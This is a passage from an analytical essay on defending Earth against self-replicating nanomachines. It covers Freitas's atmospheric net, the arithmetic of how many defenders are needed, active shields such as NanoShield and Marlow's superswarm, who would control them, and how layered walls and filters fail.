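Freitas proposed clearing the dust with a net around the whole Earth. Each defender is a non-replicating sphere a little over a micrometre across. It carries a piece of netting woven from carbon nanotubes one nanometre thick, with holes 460 nanometres wide, small enough to stop the smallest grey dust he thought possible. The plan is to launch 88 kg of these machines from each of a million sites, about one per town, to just above the dust.

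Each defender then unfolds a patch of net about a tenth of a millimetre across, and together the patches cover the planet. The defenders pull the net down through the air at 10 centimetres per second, using power from thin solar collectors. They let ordinary particles through and store the replicators in a bag of extra netting. They have to carry the replicators away because dust this fine would take about 16 years to fall 10 km through still air. One sweep of the atmosphere takes about 24 hours.

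The whole fleet weighs 88,000 tonnes, while the dust at full opacity weighs about 370 million tonnes. If the design works, the defence needs only about 1/4,200 of the dust's mass. But 24 hours is long enough for about 31 replication cycles of 46 minutes each.

Finney thought the net did not look very promising. The defenders would also have to check animals' lungs and presumably every surface on Earth, and if they missed any replicators they would have to start again. His objection is even stronger in numbers. In 24 hours, the descendants of one surviving particle can multiply about 40 trillion times. A fleet that sweeps once a day therefore has to miss fewer than one particle in 40 trillion, or the survivors will more than replace the dust it caught. (Darkness doesn't help, because both the dust and the defenders run on sunlight.)

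Freitas's own footnotes suggest this is out of reach. He estimated that when the dust had dimmed the Sun by 1 per cent, the world's insects would have about 10¹⁶ particles in their breathing tubes. That is around one in a billion of all the dust, tens of thousands of times too many. Each person's lungs would also hold about 10,000 particles. He accepted that the defence might need several sweeps, along with inspection or quarantine for insects and birds that pass through the net.

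He also expected the defenders to catch up quickly after full opacity, when growth is no longer exponential. But the dust would still produce its full-opacity mass every 46 minutes, or about 31 times during one sweep. If each defender turned its whole patch of net into a bag, the fleet could hold about 28 times that mass, which is nearly enough.

A faster net does much better. Freitas notes that the defence could sweep the atmosphere 100 times faster, in about 15 minutes, with 10,000 times as much netting. The total power stays the same because air passes through the net more slowly, which reduces the drag on each fibre. The dust grows by only 37 per cent in 15 minutes, so a net that catches just over a quarter of it on each pass is enough to reduce the total. Insects and lungs would keep releasing a few survivors, but the net would return before they had multiplied much.

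The fast net needs a much larger fleet. If the same kind of defender carried the extra netting, each site would need 880 tonnes instead of 88 kg, and the whole fleet would weigh more than twice as much as the dust at full opacity. I'd still prefer the fast net because it doesn't depend on near-perfect catching. A smaller fleet of the same kind could also work, as long as it swept the air in well under 46 minutes.

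### How many defenders are enough

The same comparison between the speed of clearing and the speed of copying applies to any replicator. Suppose that a defender takes a time *t*(destroy) to find and disable one replicator, and that both machines weigh about the same. A mass *G* of defenders then destroys *G*/*t*(destroy) of replicators per second. Meanwhile a mass *B* of replicators adds *B*/τ. The defence can hold the population steady if it destroys at least as much as the replicators add, which gives Freitas's condition:

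*G* ≥ (*t*(destroy)/τ) × *B*.

If destroying a replicator takes 10 seconds and τ is 1,000 seconds, each kilogram of defenders can hold 100 kg of replicators. Holding twice as many replicators takes twice as many defenders.

In 2006 Freitas appeared to say something different in the NanoShield proposal, a plan he wrote with Michael Vassar for protecting the Earth against replicators. They claimed that a constant concentration of defenders is enough, even if the number of replicators doubles.

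Both claims can be right because *t*(destroy) includes search time, which increases as replicators become scarcer. The following derivation is simple arithmetic, not a published result. Let each defender search a volume *k* per second and spend a handling time *h* on each replicator it finds. Let *g* and *b* be the numbers of defenders and replicators per unit volume.

A defender finds a replicator after searching for 1/(*kb*) seconds on average, so each kill takes 1/(*kb*) + *h* seconds. All the defenders in a unit of volume together make *gkb*/(1 + *khb*) kills per second, while the replicators make *b*/τ copies. The defence holds when

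*g* ≥ (1 + *khb*)/(*k*τ).

When replicators are sparse, *khb* is close to zero and the condition becomes *g* ≥ 1/(*k*τ). As Vassar and Freitas claimed, this doesn't depend on the number of replicators, because doubling the replicators makes them twice as easy to find, so the same defenders kill twice as many. When replicators are dense, a defender finds the next one almost immediately and spends nearly all its time handling them. The condition is then *g* ≥ *hb*/τ, which is Freitas's original rule.

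If τ is 1,000 seconds, *h* is 10 seconds, and there are ten times as many defenders as the sparse case requires, the defenders can keep a replicator population up to 90 times their own number from growing. At 89 replicators per defender, the population shrinks, slowly at first and then faster as the defenders have less handling to do, but at 91 it grows, and the defenders fall further behind with every copy.

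| Defenders, as a multiple of the sparse minimum | Most replicators that each defender can hold | Time to destroy 99 per cent of a sparse population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | never |
| 2 | 50 | 77 minutes |
| 10 | 90 | 8.5 minutes |
| 100 | 99 | 47 seconds |

A modest fleet of defenders can clear a small outbreak completely but lose to a large one, even if the replicators in both are identical. A defence that relies on a constant concentration of defenders therefore has to act before the replicators become dense.

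The fleet must also be large enough for the fastest replicator it might face. The fleet in the example has ten times the sparse minimum for a τ of 1,000 seconds, but exactly the minimum for a τ of 100 seconds, so it could not reduce even a very small population of the faster replicators.

These results are somewhat optimistic, since the model assumes that replicators are evenly mixed, that defenders always recognise them, and that replicators never destroy a defender. If replicators cluster, the defenders nearby will have too many to handle while most of the others search empty space. Bradbury's answer was that a defender that meets a replicator can signal many others for help, while the replicator may have few reinforcements. He called the contest entirely a numbers game and compared it to an infection, in which the immune system easily deals with one bacterium but not with a large injection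 of them.

Freitas's most ambitious surveillance scheme would use about 10²¹ microscopic monitors to visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth roughly once a year, spending 100 seconds on each. Together the monitors would take up only 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts. If a milligram of replicators were spread through a large redwood, a monitor would come across one in about a tenth of a second.

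The monitors would be very good at detecting an outbreak. Even if a single replicator with a τ of 1,000 seconds, which builds its own mass about every 17 minutes, arrived in the tree, they would probably find one of its descendants after about three hours, when there were some 30,000 descendants (calculated from Freitas's figures). But a monitor would visit any particular replicator only once a year on average. To contain the outbreak alone, the scheme would need about 30,000 times as many monitors, using around 30 times the power that humanity generated when Freitas wrote. A much denser force would therefore have to arrive soon after the monitors raised the alarm.

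False alarms would also be a serious problem. The monitors would examine about 10¹⁹ cells every second, so an error rate of one in a trillion would produce ten million false alarms per second. Freitas listed methods for telling friend from foe among the subjects that need long-term research.

### When the replicators stop copying

Freitas thought the most dangerous attack would be one in which replicators first multiply (the Build phase) and then only do damage (the Destroy phase). If both sides have equally advanced technology, he saw three advantages for the defence during the Build phase:

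- **Preparation.** The defence can build very large numbers of defenders in advance and place them where they may be needed.
- **Efficiency.** Replicators have to copy themselves and protect themselves at the same time, while defenders only have to attack.
- **Leverage.** Disabling a complex machine usually takes less material, energy, time and skill than building one. Freitas's example is a small missile that sinks a large ship.

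Finney found the last of these ironic, because people usually cite the same asymmetry as an advantage for grey goo, which only has to destroy while its opponents have something to preserve. Bradbury replied that grey goo is a threat only if it replicates, which requires keeping its own machinery intact. I think this is a good answer for the Build phase. The ratio *t*(destroy)/τ in Freitas's condition measures the leverage directly, and he expected it to be very small.

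This defence no longer works in the Destroy phase. Replicators that have stopped copying can use all their resources for destruction, so the defenders lose their advantage in efficiency. The attacker now has the advantage, because living things, like replicators, are complex and easier to break than to build. Freitas concluded that only preparation remains fully effective.

In the Destroy phase, the replicators no longer multiply, but the defence has to clear them before they do too much harm. The harm depends heavily on how many there are at the start. If they are dense enough to keep every defender busy, twice as many replicators take twice as long to clear and do twice as much damage per second, so the total damage is four times as great. (This again is simple arithmetic and assumes that each replicator does damage at a constant rate.) The result supports Freitas's view that the defence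 should attack during the Build phase, even if that requires extensive and expensive surveillance.

### Whether the defence would be ready

Much of this depends on technological parity, the assumption that both sides have equally advanced machines. Finney thought the paper departed from parity in the defence's favour, because its defenders can inspect every complex cell on the planet while its replicators waste more energy than green plants do. He expected that grey goo could wipe out the world ten times over before anyone had designed and built such a defence.

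Bradbury acknowledged that the paper assumed rough parity and had perhaps not discussed it well. He argued that the defence could start with existing instruments that detect heat and gases, and become more sophisticated as the replicators did. He also doubted that replicators could be both fast and efficient, because the chemistry that wastes least energy tends to be slow. His first argument is reasonable for detection, since infrared satellites already exist and defenders that inspect cells do not, but it doesn't show that the means of clearing an outbreak would improve at the same pace.

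Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) sided with Finney, doubting that replicators built for war would wait passively for a net to sweep them up. He compared Freitas's analysis to proving that a computer rejects wrong passwords almost perfectly and concluding that the internet is secure. People cannot reliably protect even their own computers, where they control everything, so he saw little reason to expect more success in the physical world. Bradbury replied, correctly, that replicators busy avoiding capture will copy themselves more slowly. This would raise τ and reduce the number of defenders required, but evasion would also raise *t*(destroy), so the defence gains only if τ rises by more. Neither offered figures.

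Peter McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, objected to the emphasis on detection, pointing out that early detection has often failed to prevent disaster from AIDS, wildfires and military invasions. He also saw no obvious reason why the technology for containing threats should improve faster than the technology for creating them.

Clearing a small outbreak may not require nanotechnology. Bradbury observed that diamond starts to burn in air at 870 to 1,070 K, which a propane torch can reach, and that neutron beams or strong electric currents would also destroy replicators. These methods also destroy everything else nearby, so they only suit an outbreak that is still confined. For a widespread outbreak, Bradbury suggested using nuclear weapons as a last resort, then rebuilding the planet with advanced nanotechnology.

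Freitas became a little more cautious. In 2000 he wrote that adequate defences were "readily conceived". Four years later, he and Merkle wrote that he had concluded that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. They expected a graded response like the one for fire, which runs from household extinguishers to the local fire brigade to fleets of air tankers. But fire services get regular practice, while a defence against replicators might go unused for decades before the first outbreak. Somebody would have to pay for the 88 kg of defenders in each of a million towns and maintain them throughout. Bradbury compared going without such a stockpile to practising medicine without antibiotics.

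## Active shields: layered defences modelled on the immune system

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined an active shield of machines that would patrol the environment as white blood cells patrol the body, fighting bacteria, viruses and dangerous replicators of all kinds. He called the shield "active" to distinguish it from a fixed wall.

### Protecting without threatening

The term "active shield" covers more than nanotechnology. Drexler used it for any automatic or semi-automatic system "designed to protect without threatening", and his clearest example is a missile defence in space. It would fire only at massive flights of missiles, and its builders could make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. No general would command it from day to day. It would therefore work like a mountain range between two countries, giving both some protection without threatening either.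 *The Superswarm Option* (Marlow, 2004) reprints these passages beside Marlow's own rival scheme.

A limit on what such a shield can do makes it safe, but that limit is much easier to define for missiles than for replicators. A thousand missiles taking off at once can't be mistaken for anything harmless, whereas a new replicator would be hard to pick out among trillions of bacteria. A shield that waits until a replicator is unmistakably a threat will act too late.

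Drexler knew that a shield would have to cope with anything an intelligent opponent could design. He wanted its developers to run both sides of an arms race in the laboratory and look for the minimum defence that reliably wins. He was optimistic because he expected replicators to build the defenders' hardware cheaply and AI systems to help design it. This would give the defenders the equivalent of "a million-year lead in technology", and a shield would be much less certain to work without that lead.

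### The layers of NanoShield

Vassar and Freitas proposed a layered active shield, NanoShield, for the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit that promotes defences against global catastrophes. It combines general defenders deployed when a replicator is suspected, countermeasures tailored to a replicator once it is identified, and emergency measures that themselves cause damage.

The gentlest measures can go first, on very little evidence, because they do little harm if the alarm is false. If a response does harm *C* whenever it is used and prevents harm *H* when the outbreak is real, it is worth using when the probability of a real outbreak exceeds *C*/*H*. For example, a response that does a thousandth of the harm it might prevent is worth using even if 998 alarms in a thousand are false, while one that does a tenth of the harm needs a probability above 10 per cent.

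For the general defenders, that evidence might be a new hot spot or an unfamiliar particle in an air sampler. They attack whatever fits a broad description of a replicator, so they can miss a threat that the description doesn't cover or destroy harmless things that fit it. There can also be too few defenders, since a fleet that clears a sparse outbreak may lose to a dense one.

A tailored countermeasure needs a specimen, or at least a good understanding of how the replicator works, but it can then exploit the replicator's weaknesses. Grant (1997), in the Extropians mailing list post *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, pointed out a weakness that every replicator probably has. It must recognise its own copies, or it will take them apart, so anyone who learns what signal it uses can fake it and become immune. Grant also saw that an attacker could do the same to the shield by copying the markings of the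 cells it protects.

The weakness of this layer is delay. While the defence studies the specimen and builds the countermeasure, only the general defenders stand in the way. Suppose they destroy replicators at a fraction *f* of the rate at which the replicators copy themselves. After a delay *L*, the population has grown by a factor of e^((1−*f*)*L*/τ). If the defence can tolerate a millionfold growth in that time, the general defenders need

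*f* ≥ 1 − 13.8τ/*L*,

where 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million.

| Delay before the tailored countermeasure arrives | *f* needed when τ is 1,000 s | *f* needed when τ is 100 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 62% |
| 6 hours | 36% | 94% |
| 1 day | 84% | 98.4% |
| 1 week | 97.7% | 99.8% |

These figures are simple arithmetic and apply to early growth, before food or travel limits it. At 100 per cent, the general defenders would stop the growth on their own. So a countermeasure that takes a week is useful only if the general layer can almost contain the outbreak by itself, and most of the benefit of tailoring a countermeasure comes from doing it within hours.

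Medicine is far slower than that. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* cites the design of a COVID-19 vaccine within a few days as a record. But testing and manufacturing the vaccine took most of a year before regulators authorised the first doses. A nanotechnological defence might manufacture a new countermeasure much faster, but it would still have to check that the countermeasure attacks only its target.

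Emergency measures are for outbreaks that the other layers cannot contain. NanoShield's include orbiting lasers and enormous curtains of airborne machines, and Bradbury's last resort is nuclear weapons. Marlow explains why nuclear weapons might fail. The blast could scatter a few replicators, each of which would start a new outbreak elsewhere, and an outbreak deep underground or under the sea might be out of reach. Leaders would also want strong proof of an outbreak before they destroyed a city, and the replicators would keep multiplying while the alarm was verified and the missiles were in flight. During a half-hour flight, replicators with a τ of 1,000 seconds increase sixfold, but those with a τ of 100 seconds increase 66-million-fold.

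None of this equipment exists. The Lifeboat Foundation still lists NanoShield (version 0.90.2.13) among its current programmes, though the NanoShield introduction describes biological weapons and new diseases as probably the more immediate danger. When the foundation started its NanoShield fund in 2008, its spokesman said it would not pay for curtains or laser platforms in the near future.

### How far the immune analogy goes

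The best evidence that an active shield could work is that immune systems keep animals alive. In August 1997 Nick Bostrom asked the Extropians list whether anyone had studied the feasibility of active shields against a nanotechnological enemy. Sandberg (1997) answered that immune systems do fairly well against natural replicators, though with noticeable drawbacks. They use a lot of energy, and he thought animals evolved sex, despite its own drawbacks, to improve their chances. He concluded that active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect, and that in future even our equipment might get minor infections.

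Vassar and Freitas identified two advantages that bodies have over a planet. There are many bodies, and they have evolved alongside their pathogens.

A species can survive failures of the immune system because it has many members. If immune systems fail against one new infection in a hundred, some animals die and the rest carry on. If a planetary shield fails at the same rate and each failure is fatal, the chance of losing everything passes 50 per cent by the 69th attack, assuming that attacks are independent. Natural selection also refined immune systems over millions of generations as animals with weaker defences died, whereas the designers of a planetary shield can learn only from attacks that it survives.

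The lack of co-evolution matters at the first encounter. Natural selection often restrains germs, because one that kills its hosts too quickly may run out of them, but nothing has restrained a new machine in this way. The nearest real case is an invasive species. Freitas acknowledged in 2006 that the biosphere needs time to adapt to new replicators and that people may have to step in to prevent severe damage. He was still encouraged by humanity's record with replicators, from farm animals and yeast to the engineered bacteria that have made human insulin since 1982. But people keep these replicators for their own use, so the record is weak evidence about one designed to spread.

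Recognition is a related problem. Damien Sullivan (1997) thought that white blood cells could probably use hydrogen peroxide and other oxidising chemicals to destroy a carbon nanomachine, if they attacked it. But the immune system is most sensitive to foreign proteins, so he wasn't sure it would attack a machine that had none.

Designers have some advantages that evolution lacks. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit (1991) argued that a body's immune system can respond only to invaders it has already met, while designers could program immune machines to respond to any invader that medicine has encountered anywhere. This overstates the contrast, because bodies do fight off new infections, only more slowly. A planetary shield could likewise pool experience across regions, so that every region would be ready for a replicator that had appeared in one of them. Designers can also prepare for a threat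 before it exists. The Foresight Institute expects engineers to be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before they can build it, which would give defenders time to test countermeasures.

The analogy also implies that a shield should extend throughout the area it protects, as well as around the edge. Bostrom worried that if the shield was only a wall, an enemy might need fewer resources to blow a hole in it than the defenders would need to rebuild it, and could then send machines into the unprotected interior. Sandberg replied that animals solve the same problem with a skin on the outside and an immune system throughout the inside. A shield like this is larger, more resource-intensive and more intrusive than a wall.

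### Technological parity and the faster designer

Freitas's calculations assume that defenders and replicators have equal technology, but Drexler's shield relies on the defenders having a huge lead. Which assumption is right depends on whether anything intelligent is improving the replicators.

In the 1997 debate, Bostrom proposed that once technology passes a certain level, a sea beats an island, meaning that the side holding the surrounding territory defeats whatever it surrounds, whether a hostile spore or a city. Yudkowsky (1997) added that this requires both sides to have equal technology. The rule favours the shield early on, when the defenders surround only a few replicators. Yudkowsky accordingly thought that personal immune systems could stop spores of "death goo", but not seas of it.

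Bostrom then argued that even a technological lead would not save an island forever. The number of possible designs is limited, so at some level of technology a sea can beat any island, however advanced. The sea would eventually reach that level. He concluded that some kind of immune system would have to protect the whole Earth.

Sullivan found this baffling. He replied that a sea of mindless machines doesn't reach anything. Even if somebody were behind it, one laboratory would be competing with many cities, which contain all the other engineers. The cities would need some minimum technology to survive at first, and he suggested concrete moats and water hoses. After that, they would find the sea easier and easier to fight, and would eventually treat it as raw material. Like Bradbury, he expected that people could burn early nanomachines. He did not think mindless goo covering a tenth of the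 planet would be an irreversible disaster.

Sullivan has the better argument if the replicators' design is fixed, provided that the cities can feed themselves (which he admitted none can yet do) and the replicators don't destroy them first. The defenders' position then improves with time. Grant made a similar point from biology, that living things have been surrounded by natural replicators for billions of years. But Sullivan's argument depends on the replicators being unintelligent. If an intelligence directs them, it may be better at engineering than the defenders, and it also has most of the materials.

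Yudkowsky and Sandberg disagreed about how strong the shield has to be. Sandberg wanted a sufficiently strong system and objected that one can always imagine a greater disaster. Yudkowsky answered that the shield has to be invulnerable at least to goo, including "black goo", their name for goo designed as a weapon. Black goo could use any force available to modern technology, including nuclear weapons, so a defence that keeps replicators out of a city still fails if they destroy the city with a nuclear bomb.

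Redesign makes the delay in the tailored layer much more serious. If, hypothetically, an attacker releases a new design every day and the defence takes a week to counter each one, about seven designs are always loose without a tailored countermeasure, and the general defenders have to contain them all. If the defence takes only six hours, there are usually none. Success therefore depends on how quickly the defence responds compared with how quickly new designs appear, and a large lead in knowledge helps only as far as it shortens the response.

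An attacker might not need to understand the new designs. The 1997 debaters discussed a cycle in which a programmer writes code, evolution alters it, and the programmer generalises whatever evolution finds. Sandberg warned that evolved code tends to be bloated and strange, but thought the method was very good at finding flexible solutions. Strange designs would be particularly hard for general defenders to recognise, because these defenders rely on a description of what replicators look like.

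Variety can also help the defence, because an opponent who breaks one shield would have to start again on the next. Sandberg said that in a world with nanotechnology he would invest in several active shields and make each slightly different from everybody else's. Grant argued that if everyone's cells carried different markings, an attacker would have to work hard to copy them all.

### When the shield attacks the wrong thing

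In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy objected that an immune system for the biosphere could develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere itself. Later that year, in a response to Freitas, he called any such defence "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it".

Joy proposed giving up research into the most dangerous technologies instead. Freitas replied that attempts to block the research would fail and would slow down responsible groups more than others, leaving no defence against an attacker. He quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who linked Britain's 1875 ban on private experiments with explosives and rockets to the fact that German missiles later fell on London, rather than British ones on Germany. The missiles came almost seventy years after the ban, so it can hardly be the whole explanation. Freitas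 also noted that by 2003 Joy himself wanted to "give the good guys a head start".

This is a reasonable argument against banning defensive research, but it doesn't show that anyone should switch on a particular shield. Freitas's policy of monitoring, with defences kept ready for use, suggests a compromise in which most of the shield only monitors. A sensor error leads to an unnecessary investigation rather than the destruction an armed defender would cause by mistake. But keeping the weapons in storage adds to the response delay, so the compromise works much better against slow replicators than fast ones.

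Defenders that cannot copy themselves limit the damage further. If a fleet of them attacks the biosphere, it can destroy only so much before its members wear out or run out of power. But NanoShield's general defenders have to be numerous enough to hold back a replicator about which little is known, and a fleet of that size could do a lot of harm in one mistaken attack.

Somebody might also capture a shield that works perfectly. The weapons, sensors and worldwide coverage would already be in place, so the new owner would only have to change the list of targets. Drexler's limits are meant to prevent this, but they work only if nobody can remove them. Designers need to be able to update the shield when new replicators appear, and anyone who stole their access could alter it too.

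### The Superswarm Option

Marlow, a novelist, called Drexler's idea "seemingly suicidal" because he took active shields to be weapons of mass destruction controlled by an infallible non-human intelligence. Drexler describes them much more mildly in the passages Marlow reprints. Marlow's alternative is itself a kind of active shield, with the important difference that its defenders copy themselves.

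The superswarm would fill the air, the oceans and the ground before any outbreak began. Each member would continually transmit a signal that all is well. If the signals in some area stopped or weakened, the surrounding members would attack from all sides, multiplying while they took apart hostile machines. They would build their copies from the dismantled replicators where possible, and otherwise from nearby material that the replicators might have used. Roving scouts would also have to check in physically at changing places and times, so that a missing scout would raise the alarm.

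Signalling by silence is a clever way to deal with fast replicators, which may destroy a sentry before it can call for help. Marlow adds that jamming the signals would be useless, because jamming also starts the counterattack. But this means that anyone with a jammer could make the swarm multiply wherever they liked, without building a replicator. Marlow expects false alarms to do little damage, since the swarm attacks only hostile machines. However, the swarm also consumes inanimate material to grow, and he says only that it should make as many copies as its mission requires. If silence triggers the swarm when there is no enemy to defeat, that rule gives no clear point at which it should stop multiplying.

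He admits that if the superswarm itself went rogue on a large scale, it would do so everywhere at once and nothing could stop it. He calls the plan insane, but thinks failing to carry it out would probably be more insane. His main safeguard is to have no central command, so that healthy parts of the swarm can attack any part that goes wrong. This should work against a local fault, but not against a flaw that every member shares, and because the members are copies, they would share nearly all their flaws.

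Even rare faults are a problem in a large swarm. Freitas's scheme to inspect the world's living cells needed about 10²¹ monitors. If the superswarm had that many members, each would need a failure rate below one in 10²³ a year to keep the chance of any becoming a working rogue below one per cent a year. This calculation treats the failures as independent. Defenders that cannot copy themselves do not have to meet this standard, because a single faulty one can do very little. Marlow has good reason to want defenders already in place, but factories could make more of them beforehand, and letting them replicate gives up a great deal of safety.

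### Who would control it

Drexler suggested that cooperating democracies might build shields on their own initiative, while letting other countries verify what the system would and would not do. NanoShield also puts a coalition of democracies in charge. Such a coalition could probably agree on a design faster than the whole world, and its members have some practice holding officials to account.

If Bostrom was right that a shield has to protect the whole Earth, the coalition would have to operate its machines in countries that never joined. Those countries would have foreign weapons permanently on their territory, and inspection rights might not reassure them.

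The Foresight Institute also objects to concentrating so much power. It accepts that ever smaller groups may become able to kill everyone, and that stopping them might require surveillance on an almost unimaginable scale. But the more power an organisation has, the harder ambitious people will compete to run it, and the worse the consequences if it fails. The institute therefore proposes many shields that monitor one another as well as watching for dangerous replicators. If one misuses its weapons, the rest combine to shut it down.

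Monitoring would work like a bomb-sniffing dog, which reveals only whether a bag contains explosives. Sensors would collect encrypted data, and software would disclose only the data that met criteria everyone had agreed on in advance. Misuse of the data is the hardest part to police, because other shields can detect an illegitimate attack but not a secret leak of information.

Whether several shields are safer than one depends on how they are arranged. Suppose that a new replicator has a 10 per cent chance of defeating any given shield, independently of the others. If five shields overlap everywhere, the chance that it defeats all five is one in 100,000, though shields with common components would fail together more often. If each of the five instead guards its own fifth of the planet, the chance that at least one region falls is 41 per cent, and replicators from that region can then surround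 the other four. The overlapping arrangement is far better at stopping replicators, but it puts five sets of armed machines in every country, each of which might attack something harmless by mistake.

The institute wants the shields' enforcement rules to be open source so that everyone can check them, but attackers could then test new replicators against an exact copy of the shield until one got through. A partial solution would be to publish the rules and the limits on the weapons, but keep secret the markings that each shield uses to recognise its own machines, and change those markings often. This resembles ordinary cryptography, where the method is public and only the key is secret.

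Reaching that arrangement may be the hardest step. If several powers can design a shield before any can build one, each has reason to fear that a rival will deploy first and then stop the others from following. That fear could provoke an attack even if nobody wants a war. The institute recommends that everyone deploy at the same time, but admits that it has no simple answer to this problem. It also fears that an active shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. The United States and China would also have to give up considerable military power.

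The same disagreement appeared in the 1997 debate. Finney predicted stable regions of cooperating replicators with shifting war zones between them, which is close to a world of many shields. Bostrom expected the first power with nanotechnology to dominate everyone else before a balance could form. Sullivan doubted that a laboratory would gain much by trying this, because it would soon need doctors, aircraft designers and other people whose knowledge it had just destroyed. That might deter a small group of researchers, but a large country has its own doctors and aircraft designers, so it would have much less to lose.

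## Sealed walls, filters and checkpoints

A wall is easier to design than an active shield because it only has to stop the replicators that reach it. Drexler wanted walls that keep replicators in, so that researchers could experiment on them safely. In NanoShield and in designs for shelters against mirror bacteria, walls are meant to keep replicators out. Both kinds need openings, since a laboratory is useless if nothing comes out of it and people in a refuge need air. Most of the difficulty is in controlling what passes through them.

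### Drexler's sealed laboratory

*Engines of Creation* describes a sealed assembler laboratory about the size of a thumb. A researcher plugs it into a computer and directs the molecular arms inside it from the screen. The workspace is no wider than a human hair, but that leaves room for millions of assemblers. Drexler surrounds it with these layers, from the inside out:

- sensors that detect anything trying to leave
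- a small, strong shell
- a demolition charge of metal and oxidiser, about the size of a peppercorn
- thermal insulation
- a thick shell of diamond composite
- more sensors, which detect anyone trying to break in

Only fine wires for power and signals pass through the layers. If either set of sensors detects a puncture, the charge burns in a fraction of a second and becomes almost as hot as the surface of the Sun. No machine in the workspace could survive that, and the diamond shell holds in the hot gas, so anyone who opens the laboratory finds only remains.

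Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* points out that for a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall several kilometres thick for a person. But a replicator might be able to use the wall as raw material. If it could dig through diamond as fast as it can build, it would advance by its own length in each replication time τ. With τ at 100 seconds, a machine a micrometre across would get through a centimetre in 12 days, and the smallest machine Freitas considered would take about five months. (These times come from simple arithmetic, not a published estimate.) The wall's thickness only delays escape, so the laboratory's safety depends on its sensors and the charge.

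The laboratory also lets out information, so a researcher who has made a working replicator inside could send its design to anyone with an unrestricted assembler. Drexler's answer was to give the public only limited assemblers, which make approved products and cannot copy themselves. Researchers could experiment freely, even from another state, in laboratories that keep their work confidential and answer to regulators for what leaves the building. Like Freitas, the Foresight Institute expects somebody to evade the rules eventually, and sees the rules' main purpose as buying time to develop defences.

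### Fog curtains and sterile bubbles

The Lifeboat Foundation's curtains would be made of utility fog, a swarm of microscopic robots that grip one another with extendable arms and can behave like a solid or a fluid. NanoShield would use the curtains to close off the air around an outbreak, and sterile bubbles to keep smaller spaces clean. By rough arithmetic, the bubbles seem much more promising.

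A curtain 10 km high around an outbreak with a radius of 65 km would have an area of about 4,000 square kilometres. If it blocked the wind, a wind of 10 metres per second would push on each square metre with a force equal to the weight of about 6 kg. If it filtered the wind instead, around 10¹⁵ cubic metres of air would cross it each day.

By comparison, *Last Line of Defense*, by the shelter designer Ulrik Horn, allows only 160 cubic metres of fresh air a day for four people. The curtain would have to filter some seven trillion times as much air, so its filters would have to be seven trillion times better to let through the same number of replicators from equally contaminated air. A leaky curtain could not keep the country beyond it sterile, but it might still be useful because it would reduce the number of new outbreaks that defenders have to clear.

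People and goods are harder to clean than air. A gatekeeper can burn a replicator off a metal tool, but not out of a passenger's lungs. Inspecting the passenger means finding a few replicators among the tens of trillions of bacteria in a human body.

Quarantine avoids some of this difficulty. With τ at 1,000 seconds, one of Freitas's smallest replicators would grow to a milligram in under eight hours if it had enough material, and by then it would be fairly easy to detect, though too late to save the passenger. A day's isolation would therefore expose most fast replicators, but not one that stays dormant until it is inside, which is an obvious strategy for a replicator directed by an intelligence. Passengers would also need separate rooms, because otherwise one infected late in the day could infect the others just before release.

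A simpler solution for goods comes from the sealed laboratory. A refuge with its own factory could import designs and make the goods inside, so fewer objects would have to cross the boundary. It would still need raw materials, but most of these can withstand much harsher sterilisation than people or finished goods can.

### The arithmetic of layers

No filter stops everything, but several in a row can come close. Let *p*₁ be the pass fraction of the first layer, *p*₂ that of the second, and so on. If the layers fail independently, the pass fraction of the whole system is the product

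*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

If replicators arrive at an average rate λ, then λ*P* of them get through per unit of time. The chance of no breach over a time *T* is

e^(−λ*PT*).

If 10¹⁰ replicators arrive each day and the pass fraction is 10⁻¹⁴, the system lets in 0.0001 a day on average, or one about every 27 years. The chance of avoiding any breach is 96 per cent over one year, but only about 37 per cent over 27 years.

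Adding layers greatly improves these odds for little extra effort. One more filter that passes one replicator in 2,000 would extend the average wait from 27 years to about 55,000. To offset that one filter, an attacker who relies on numbers alone would have to send 2,000 times as many replicators.

### Flaws that the layers share

The product is correct only if the layers really are independent. Suppose that a fraction *s* of the arriving replicators can bypass every layer in the same way. The pass fraction becomes

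*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

which can never be smaller than *s*. If a bad seal lets one millionth of the air flow around all the filters, 10,000 of the 10¹⁰ daily arrivals get in every day, and extra filters make no difference. Each filter therefore needs its own seal, so that air leaking past one still has to go through the next.

Seals are also easy to get wrong. CDC's *The Effectiveness of DIY Air Filtration Units* warns that leaks and gaps could substantially affect the performance of home-built air cleaners, and that most people who build them have no equipment to test them. A small leak only makes a room air cleaner less effective, but the same leak in a refuge's air supply could kill everyone inside.

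Checkpoints can have the same problem without any physical gap. If five checkpoints all check arriving machines against one list of approved products, someone who gets a replicator onto that list can get it past all five. Drexler's laboratories have a similar weakness if they are all built alike, since a replicator that can leave one without alerting its sensors can probably leave them all.

Filters can also share a less obvious flaw if they are all weak against the same thing. One commenter on Horn's post notes that high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters do worst with particles about 0.3 micrometres across, and better with both larger and smaller ones. Suppose, to exaggerate, that 1 per cent of particles are the worst size, and that a filter lets through one in 100 of those but only one in a million of the rest. Overall, it lets through about one particle in 10,000. Two such filters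 in a row let through about one in a million, rather than the one in 100 million expected if they were independent, because nearly everything that gets through the first is the size that the second also handles badly. A designer should therefore rate each layer by its performance against the worst size, especially if an attacker can choose the size of the replicator.

A small leak in a filter is more dangerous with replicators than with dust. If a filter lets through one part in 10¹⁴ of a poisonous dust, the people behind it receive a negligible dose. But a single replicator that gets in and finds food is as dangerous as the last survivor of a sweep. It can undo a 10¹⁴-fold reduction in about 32 replication times, or nine hours with τ at 1,000 seconds.

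If the air, the surfaces and the inhabitants' immune systems together give an entrant only one chance in 100 of starting a population, the average wait for a disaster is 100 times longer than if every entrant succeeded. Like Sandberg's animals, a refuge with good internal defences can manage with a less perfect outer barrier.

### A shelter against mirror bacteria

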